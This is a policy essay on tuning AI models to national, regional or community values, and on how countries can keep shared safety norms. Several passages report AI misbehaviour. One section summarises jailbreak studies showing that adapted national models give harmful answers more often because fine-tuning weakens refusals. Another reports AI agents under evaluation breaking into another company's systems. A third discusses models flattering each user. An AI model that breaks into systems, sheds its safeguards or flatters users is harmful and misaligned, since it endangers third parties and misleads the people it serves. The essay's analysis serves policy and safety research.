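Matching the population does surprisingly badly because the model gives answers without regard to who is asking. In Northland, the 60 people who favour staying are advised to stay 60% of the time, and the 40 who favour going are advised to go 40% of the time, so on average 36 + 16 = 52 people get advice that matches their view. Southland adds another 52. A model that set out both views would not fit in the table, because all 200 people would find their view in its answer but none would get a recommendation.

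National tuning therefore suits 20 more people than a single global answer, but still leaves 80 with an answer they disagree with. The gain depends on how much the countries differ. If both countries split 60–40 in favour of staying, a single global answer suits 120 people and national tuning adds nothing. If they split 90–10 and 10–90, national tuning raises the total from 100 to 180.

User steering reaches 200 only if all 100 people who dislike the global answer change their settings. If a fifth of them do, the total rises to 120, which national defaults achieve without any changes by users. If the same share of dissatisfied users changed their settings under national defaults, the total would be 136. The choice of default therefore still matters a great deal if people rarely change their settings.

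### What user steering leaves unsolved

A benefits office needs one rule about whether a son's income reduces his mother's care allowance, and its chatbot has to give mother and son the same rule. Parliament settles the disagreement over that rule when it writes the law. Poland's assistant in the mObywatel app avoids most of the remaining choices by not giving opinions. But even a cautious assistant has to mention one option first, such as care by relatives or care by the state.

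It isn't obvious who should steer an AI used in schools. A pupil, her parents and her teacher may each want a different answer about religion or marriage. If every family chose its own settings, the class would have no common text to argue about. An AI that shows the range of reasonable views suits a classroom better, although somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable, as education ministries already do for textbooks.

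Steering also shouldn't change facts. A Korean user can fairly ask for the best arguments that Dokdo belongs to Korea, but it is still a fact that Japan claims the islets. Sorensen and colleagues separate correct answers, which people can verify or almost everyone accepts, from merely reasonable ones. In principle, that limits steering to the reasonable ones, but people who disagree about a subject often disagree about which of its claims are facts.

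A model that follows each user can easily end up flattering them. It could tell the son that he owes his mother nothing and tell his mother that he owes her everything. Both would count towards the 200 satisfied people, but their quarrel would be no closer to an end. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that developers train models to be agreeable, while pluralism needs disagreement to stay visible. It proposes that a model should state the limits of its perspective, point out conflicts between values, and change its answer when given a good reason but not merely because the user pushes.

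Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish personalization from pluralism. A system may perfectly predict what one person wants to hear without representing any of what that person's neighbours think.

### How values vary between and within countries

How much national tuning can achieve depends on how closely people's values follow national borders. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three sets of surveys, including representative samples from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Autonomy, good relationships and competence ranked high nearly everywhere. Only conformity values seemed likely to be shared by members of one culture and not by others.

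When most people in every country agree with each other, a single global answer already suits most of them. If 90 people in Northland and 90 in Southland thought the son should at least telephone his mother, that advice would suit 180 people with or without national tuning.

Newer data show that the answer depends on the subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, used answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries to 243 questions in the World Values Survey. They calculated what share of the variation lay between countries, using the intraclass correlation:

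share between countries = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

In the 60–40 example, the two countries have opposite majorities even though only 4% of the variance in answers is between countries. If "stay" counts as 1 and "go" as 0, the average over all 200 people is 0.5 and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two countries' averages, 0.6 and 0.4, are each 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is 4% of 0.25.

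The next table lists the shares that Palikot and colleagues found for four subjects and the pair of opposite splits that would produce each one. The translation is rough because the real data cover many countries and many kinds of question.

| Subject | Share between countries | Splits with the same share | People suited by two national answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% | 65–35 and 35–65 | 130 of 200 |
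| Migration | 17% | 71–29 and 29–71 | 142 |
| Religion | 26% | 75–25 and 25–75 | 150 |
| Sexuality | 31% | 78–22 and 22–78 | 156 |

Differences within countries were larger than differences between them, even on religion and sexuality. On sexuality, where nationality matters most, a national answer would still conflict with the views of more than one person in five in this example.

National culture may still be important even if it accounts for a small share of the variation in survey answers. Those answers contain a lot of random error, because people misread questions or answer in a bad mood, and the calculation counts all of it as variation within countries. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*, therefore compared the average answers of towns and regions, where much of this error cancels out, and found that nations account for most of the differences. The shares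 can also change over time. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, studied 76 countries and found that values to do with tolerance and self-expression have diverged, especially between rich Western countries and the rest.

A large share of the variation in values can lie within countries without known groups holding opposing views. Akaliyski and colleagues found that ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explained very little that nations didn't already explain. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* reports that followers of the same religion resemble one another across borders, but that nationality predicts people's values better than religion does. The 40 people in Northland who disagree with the majority probably don't all live in one province or attend one church, and many of them are the majority's neighbours and children.

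### The case for national tuning

The best argument for national tuning is that a model without it still has a default, and a few companies in the United States and China chose most of the defaults that people now encounter. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls one of them the "Silicon Valley default". Communications of the ACM's *Global AI Cultures* adds that companies in a few rich regions control much of the data as well as the models. The global answer in the 200-person example suited half the people, but a default chosen abroad could suit far fewer. If 90% of a country wants one answer and foreign engineers choose the other, national tuning raises the number of people who get the answer they want from 10 in every 100 to 90.

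This argument is strongest where people in a country mostly agree with each other but differ from people in the developer's country. The survey evidence suggests this is most likely on religion and sexuality, which are also the subjects on which dissenters have the most to lose. A gay teenager in a conservative country may have nobody to ask except a chatbot, and the foreign default could be better for that teenager.

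Developers can move a model towards a national average. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, turned survey answers from 20 countries into about 500,000 training examples, each with a dilemma, a preferred reply and a rejected one. They tuned a small Llama model separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and tested each version against a different study of national cultures. The average error fell for all five countries, with the smallest drop for Japan (15.7%) and the largest for India (27.7%).

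Agarwal and colleagues also showed people pairs of answers, one from the tuned model and one from the original, without identifying the models, and asked which answer was more typical of values in their country. Indians and Japanese picked the tuned model's answer about 70% of the time. Brazilians picked it 58% of the time, which could have been chance. An Indian who rejects the values typical of India could still recognise them, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone got advice they agreed with.

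If national tuning worked fully, it would also widen the range of models in the world. Northland and Southland would offer two opinions between them instead of one global answer. So far the widening looks modest. Agarwal and colleagues found that their five tuned models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' own profiles, and another training method raised this to 30%. The training examples preserved most of the diversity, so the loss occurred mainly in post-training.

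Models already in use are little more encouraging. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), which shares several authors with *PLURAL*, tested six models built for Indian languages and found that they matched Indian values and practices no better than global models did, and sometimes worse. Shared origins may be part of the reason, since CNAS finds that three-fifths of the foreign base models in national projects are American. Political answers are an exception. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, Chinese models' assessments of political figures differed considerably from those of Western models, so they did add to the range of answers.

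Cowen distinguishes diversity across societies from diversity within one. The distinction applies here because a wider range of opinions among the world's models may not reach any particular user. If Northland adds a national model and leaves ChatGPT available, its citizens have one more option. If it replaces ChatGPT with the national model, the range of opinions worldwide still grows, but the 40 dissenters in Northland lose a model whose answers may have matched their views. They could still benefit from Southland's model if it has open weights and works in their language.

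### Protecting a group and restricting its members

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka offers a way to tell these two policies apart. He distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of a larger society, from internal restrictions, which limit members' freedom to question the group's customs. He generally defends external protections and objects to internal restrictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Quebec's limits on English as an example of an external protection, because they restrict people outside the French-speaking group. Its example of an internal restriction is a membership rule among the Pueblo, a Native American people, that excludes the children of women who marry outsiders.

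The same policy can protect one group and weaken another. In 1992 France wrote into its constitution that the language of the Republic is French, partly as a defence against English. The Constitutional Council relied on that sentence in 1999 when it found that the European charter for regional and minority languages conflicted with the constitution. It relied on it again in 2021 to strike down a provision for teaching mainly in regional languages, such as Breton, in state schools. Breton had fallen from about a million speakers around 1950 to roughly 200,000 by the 2010s. Most of that decline came before 1992, after generations of schooling only in French, but the amendment made it harder to reverse. French radio quotas were more generous to regional languages, since songs in those languages count towards them.

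This happened without a ban on speaking Breton in private. Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, argues that a state can disempower a minority without violating any member's individual rights. It can encourage settlers to move into the minority's territory, redraw internal boundaries or choose the language of public life. He also accuses majorities of hypocrisy for limiting immigration and making newcomers learn the national language to protect their own culture, then calling a minority illiberal for wanting similar protection.

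A government that wants protection from American models can be criticized on the same grounds if it gives its own minorities no protection. Suppose France offered every citizen a free chatbot with excellent French and poor Breton. French speakers would gain protection from an English-centred product, but Breton speakers would have a new reason to switch to French, even though they could still write in Breton. User steering, such as a setting for Breton, wouldn't help them much if the model had been trained on too little Breton to write it well. They would need support as a group, such as public money for Breton texts and for fluent speakers to rate the model's answers.

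How much a national model restricts dissenters depends on whether they can use a different one. Funding the model restricts nobody, but blocking its competitors or making it the only chatbot that pupils may use restricts everyone who disagrees with its values. Making it the default is somewhere in between, because people can switch but many won't.

In the *PLURAL* data, Agarwal and colleagues reproduced people's survey answers without correcting them, including the view that men have more right to a job than women. Where that view is common, a model that matched the national average might advise a woman to give way to a male applicant. The model would reflect the country's views accurately but wouldn't help her, and whether it also restricted her would depend on whether she could easily ask another one. The tuned models' answers about gender equality changed little on average, so this risk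 comes more from the goal of matching the national average than from anything the experiment produced.

### Regional and community models

If a nation is too large a unit, a government could tune models for smaller units. Catalonia launched a regional language model in 2023, according to CNAS. In the first half of 2026, five regions started six more sovereign AI projects, as many as in the previous three years combined. The regions were Tamil Nadu and Odisha in India, Bavaria in Germany, Sarawak in Malaysia and Ulsan in South Korea. Not all regional projects produce models. For example, an earlier one in the German state of Hesse was a supercomputer.

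Regional models make the most sense for language. Tamil politicians have resisted the spread of Hindi in schools since the 1930s, and an Indian model that worked best in Hindi would revive that fight. A Tamil model would be what Kymlicka calls an external protection, which shields a minority from the decisions of the larger society. Catalonia has a similar interest in a model that works well in Catalan.

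Regional versions are less promising for values. Suppose that Northland has two regions of 50 people each. On the coast, 40 people think the son should stay and 10 think he should go. Inland, 20 think he should stay and 30 think he should go. A single national answer would suit 60 people, and regional answers would suit 70. But if both regions split 30–20, like the country as a whole, regional answers would still suit only 60. Akaliyski and colleagues' results suggest that real regions are usually closer to this second case.

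Regions have minorities too. Only about a third of adults in Catalonia mainly speak Catalan, and one of its valleys has its own official language, Aranese. Tamil speakers disagree about whether to marry across caste lines, and a model tuned to the Tamil average would have to favor one side or avoid the question. Orlowski and colleagues compare culture to a fractal, a shape that shows new detail however closely one looks. If they are right, people will disagree within any group a model is tuned to, however small the group is.

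There is also less evidence for smaller groups. *PLURAL* uses 100 people per country, chosen to match the population by sex, four age bands and three levels of education. That makes 24 groups of about four people each, so a model for young women with little schooling would be based on the opinions of about four women.

Communities that people join by choice, such as a church or an online forum, avoid part of the problem, because members have more in common and can leave. A community's own model could still favor its leaders' views. In the 1970s Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo, challenged the rule that excluded her children from tribal membership, and the US Supreme Court held in 1978 that she couldn't bring the case in federal court. If the tribe ran a chatbot, its answers would presumably follow that rule. Switching chatbots would be far easier for her than leaving her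 people, but speakers of a small language may have only one model that works well in it.

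## Effects on shared safety norms

National models need not weaken shared safety norms if governments can separate questions about local values from questions about dangers that cross borders. Chatbots in Jakarta and Oslo can give opposite advice about living together before marriage without making anyone in the other country worse off. But if either chatbot helps a user spread a disease, people in both countries could die.

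### Values and hazards

States may reasonably differ on some of the values that shape a model's behaviour, such as those concerning religion, manners and contested history. For example, a Korean model may call Dokdo Korean while a Japanese model calls it Japanese. Diplomats will complain about such differences, but neither model endangers anyone by taking its country's position.

The other layer consists of hazards that cross borders, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly defines loss of control as a situation where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel examines a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. It warns that a local failure of this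 kind could spread across borders.

A practical way to decide which layer a rule belongs in is to ask who suffers if a country gets it wrong. Bad advice about marriage from a Norwegian model mostly harms Norwegians, who can demand a change. If a Norwegian model helps attackers shut down hospitals abroad, the people harmed have no such say. Rules about hazards also rest on values, but governments already share those values. Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, including states that agree on little else.

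### Three disputed cases

Blasphemy seems clearly a matter of national values, but a government could argue that it is also a cross-border hazard. Pakistan's law allows the death penalty for insulting the Prophet Muhammad, while Irish voters removed blasphemy from their constitution in 2018. Yet in 2006, protests over a Danish newspaper's cartoons of Muhammad led to more than 100 deaths, mostly outside Denmark.

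Accepting this argument would let the people most willing to riot decide what every model may say. Governments have already debated this issue for human speech. From 1999, Muslim-majority states sponsored UN resolutions against the "defamation of religions", and Western states voted against them. In 2011 the Human Rights Council dropped the phrase and agreed on a text that condemns incitement to imminent violence. The same compromise could work for models. Each country would set its own rules on blasphemy, and shared safety norms would prohibit incitement to violence.

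Governments agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a teenager to commit suicide, but the harm falls mainly on the user and the user's family, so it doesn't cross borders as a pathogen does. They disagree about assisted dying, which the Netherlands and Canada allow under certain conditions and many other countries treat as a crime. In countries that still punish attempted suicide, advice to contact the authorities could get a user into trouble. A common minimum standard on self-harm seems right, with local rules about the law and where to find help.

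Claims about elections are the hardest to cover with a shared safety norm. A model that gives voters the wrong polling date does obvious damage, and anyone can check the date. But governments can disagree about who won. After the 2020 election in Belarus, President Lukashenko's government declared a landslide and the European Union refused to recognise the result. A global norm against "false election claims" would have given Lukashenko grounds to demand that chatbots repeat the official count. A narrower rule could forbid models from running thousands of fake accounts to influence another country's vote, whichever candidate the accounts favour.

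In all three cases, it is easier to define the limit by an act, such as inciting violence or running fake accounts, than by a topic. Governments that want control have a reason to prefer topics. China's standard for chatbots, for example, lists separatism alongside pornography as a safety risk.

### Frequencies, colour television and common minimum rules

Broadcasters have long combined shared technical rules with national content. Two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, so European governments began to coordinate frequencies in the 1920s. In 1961, governments from both sides of the Cold War agreed in Stockholm on a plan for television and FM radio. The plan didn't govern what stations broadcast, and the Soviet Union took part while jamming Western radio stations whose programmes it disliked.

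In the 1960s West Germany developed a colour television system called PAL, and France developed one called SECAM. They differed mainly in how they carried the colour signal. Most of Western Europe chose PAL, but France kept SECAM, largely to protect its television manufacturers and earn licence fees, and in 1965 it won the Soviet Union's support. East Germany also adopted SECAM, so an ordinary East German colour set showed West German programmes in black and white.

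The split between PAL and SECAM was costly but not dangerous. Manufacturers had to sell sets that could handle both systems, and broadcasters had to convert programmes. Many studios in SECAM countries worked in PAL and converted the signal just before transmission, because SECAM pictures were awkward to mix. National industrial aims were enough to split the standard, and French culture had little to do with it, since a French play looks much the same in either system.

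The European Union's television rules set common minimum requirements on matters such as advertising, the protection of children and incitement to hatred, but each country may be stricter with its own channels. A channel that follows the rules of the country where it is based can generally broadcast to other member countries.

This arrangement limits the protections a country can enforce. Sweden banned television advertising aimed at children under 12, but in 1997 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it couldn't apply the ban to channels broadcasting from other member states, such as Britain. The rules do include an emergency exception, which Lithuania used in 2015 to suspend a Russian-language channel, licensed in Sweden, for three months over incitement to hatred.

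Broadcasting suggests that national AI models can express different values while countries keep shared safety norms, provided that governments define the shared hazards narrowly, test for them using the same methods, and accept one another's results.

A hypothetical example shows why the list should be narrow. Suppose 190 states consider a list of ten hazards, and each state has a 95% chance of accepting any one item. If these chances are independent, about 60% of the states, or 114, accept the whole list. If the list also includes rules on blasphemy, self-harm and election claims, each with a 60% chance of acceptance, only about 25 states accept all thirteen items. In reality, the same states would often reject several items, so fewer would drop out, but each disputed item would still reduce support.

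Shared AI safety norms would be harder to enforce than a broadcast frequency plan. Broadcasters have some reason to follow the plan because ignoring it ruins their own signal too, whereas a developer that skips safety tests saves money and may harm only strangers. States would therefore need some way to verify one another's tests. The EU has a court to enforce its television rules, but no such court exists for AI worldwide.

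### Safeguards in adapted models

Even if states agree on the hazards, a national model may handle them worse than the foreign model it was built on. Chae and colleagues, who found that national models often did worse than GPT-4o on knowledge of their own cultures, also tested how often people could push models into harmful answers. Meta's Llama3-8B gave harmful answers in 15.6% of attempts. The rate was two to three times as high, roughly 31% to 47%, for the Thai and Nordic models built on it. For models from smaller companies that serve mainly a domestic market, it was 32.2% to 73.6%.

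Llama3-8B is again the fairest comparison. The wider range is harder to interpret because the developers also differ in budget and experience. Chae and colleagues note that the Thai and Swedish developers published no account of safety measures for their models.

Further training can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards because it changes the same parameters that produce refusals of harmful requests. For example, a model trained on thousands of Thai questions that all get helpful answers may become more likely to answer harmful requests too. A developer can also start from an early version of an open model that has had no safety training and forget to add any. Developers can address both problems with fairly little effort by including examples of refusals in the local language and repeating the safety tests after training.

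These results provide little evidence about hazards that cross borders. The test covered crime, exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history, but had no separate category for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A small model that easily complies with harmful requests may also lack the information to help much with a weapon.

All the models date from 2024. More recent evidence on languages shows that the original models have weak points too. In 2025 Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint exercise with partners that included Japan, Kenya, France and the European Commission. They tested two open models in ten languages, from French to Telugu, and found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. In November 2026 the UN panel found, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, that users can get around safety protections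 more easily in some languages with little digital text.

Neither finding shows whether adaptation still weakens safeguards in the larger national models of 2026. That would require testing each model against its base model. The panel does recommend writing test questions with native speakers, which gives local developers a useful role. A Thai team is better placed than a Californian one to notice that a model refuses a request in English but complies when it is written in Thai slang.

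### Who answers for an adapted model

Responsibility becomes unclear when several developers work on the same model in turn. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, for example, builds on Singapore's SEA-LION, which builds on models such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, according to Fulcrum. If Sahabat-AI gives a dangerous answer, the fault could lie with a company in China or the United States, a team in Singapore or one in Indonesia.

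The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's ordinary duties then cover only the modification.

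Few national projects come close to this threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the base of one of Poland's PLLuM models, on about 15 trillion tokens. For a model of fixed size, computing power grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so to reach the threshold the Polish team would have had to train it on about 5 trillion more, probably far more Polish text than anyone has collected. A team that used 50 billion tokens would use about 0.3% of the original computing power, and Meta would remain the only provider under these rules, though it can hardly answer for changes it didn't make.

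Computing power is also a poor guide to safety, because a developer can weaken a model's refusals with very little training. Even a developer whose changes to a model cross the threshold usually has duties only about documentation, copyright and training data. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce serious risks only for the most powerful models, which it calls models with systemic risk. This makes some sense for hazards that cross borders, since the most capable models can give the most dangerous help.

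Other European rules cover part of the gap. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems apply if a ministry builds an adapted model into a system that decides who gets benefits. New EU liability rules, due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, so an injured user could sue the company that adapted the model. These liability rules exempt free open-source software that its developers supply outside a business.

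The EU's AI Act does little for safety in Thailand or Indonesia, where it doesn't apply unless a developer also offers the model in Europe. A state that adapts a model may also be its owner, main customer and regulator, as Poland's digital ministry largely is for PLLuM. The simplest rule would require whoever last changed a model to repeat the safety tests and publish the results, and someone outside the ministry to check them.

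### The Grok bans

Indonesia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 15 January, all for nearly the same reason. At the end of 2025, xAI had released a feature that let users make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Fortune (2026) reports that Malaysia's regulator had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January and found their replies insufficient. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains that the existing safeguards relied largely on users to report images afterwards.

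The governments that banned the foreign model mostly appealed to norms that other countries share, so the bans may not be a sign of fragmentation. Indonesia's minister called such images a serious violation of "human rights, dignity and the safety of citizens", DW reports. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, the Philippines treated the feature as a cybercrime and a form of online child abuse.

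Countries with quite different attitudes to sex also objected. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In November, two American attorneys general sued Musk's companies over sexualised images (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026).

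National values did play some part. Indonesia and Malaysia have strict rules against online pornography, and Malaysia complained in its statement of "obscene" and "indecent" images as well as non-consensual ones. If Grok had made nude pictures only of consenting adults, both countries might still have objected, but Britain probably wouldn't have. Governments agreed about consent and the protection of children, but not about decency in general.

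The bans produced at least formal concessions. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access* reports that Indonesia decided on 1 February to restore access to Grok, after X promised in writing to comply with Indonesian law. An Indonesian official said the ministry would keep monitoring the service and could suspend it again, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot*. Fulcrum reports that all three countries lifted their bans only after xAI placed new restrictions on image generation.

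But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit AI-generated images on Grok's platform. Three governments had won promises from xAI but had no common test of whether it kept them. The episode is good evidence that countries with different values can share a norm, but weaker evidence that they can enforce it separately.

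### Joint tests and joint declarations

Some governments already test models together. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Kenya and the European Union but not China, launched a network of AI safety institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the exercise in ten languages was part of its work. That exercise required the institutes to agree in practice on a common set of questions and on what counts as a safe answer. But the group is small, and its results don't oblige any developer to change a model.

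In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and help verify them. Iceland, which allows same-sex marriage, signed alongside the United Arab Emirates, where gay sex is a crime. Governments evidently don't need to agree about sexuality to call for control of AI together. However, the text is only a declaration, with no deadline or penalty.

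The Paris Call of 9 November goes further, since companies signed it too. In the version published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. It singles out the hazards of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It doesn't mention religion, decency or history. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and acknowledge the risk of someone removing the safeguards from an open model.

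The Paris Call comes close to a narrow list with common tests, but most of the testing hasn't happened yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies at the first signing and notes that the Call sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Two weeks later President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles for market access. That requirement would give the text some force, but an American company shut out of a market could call it a trade barrier.

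On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a global framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, independent oversight and support for countries that lack expertise. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants it within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December. Although his request shows that the UN's leadership wants an agreement, it doesn't show that member states have reached one.

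The summit's hosts saw no conflict between shared safety and national control. Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and supported keeping the most advanced models under human control. She wants governments that buy a model to be able to shut off access in an emergency. Macron made similar demands at the UN in September. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he wants each region to develop its own language models and to be able to audit the ones it uses.

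The clearest division so far is over international control of AI and has little to do with culture. In the same debate, President Trump said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and spoke of maintaining American leadership. China proposed its own global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, with Shanghai as a possible base. If safety standards do split, the cause is more likely to be governments protecting their own industries and influence, as with SECAM, than disagreement over what chatbots tell people about subjects such as marriage.

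The prediction therefore looks right about values, but its condition remains untested because the two countries with the most advanced models haven't accepted a common list or common tests. A very short list would have the best chance of being accepted. At a UN Security Council meeting in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also proposed ways for states to verify one another's commitments, though Washington and Beijing might well agree to the ban sooner than to verification.
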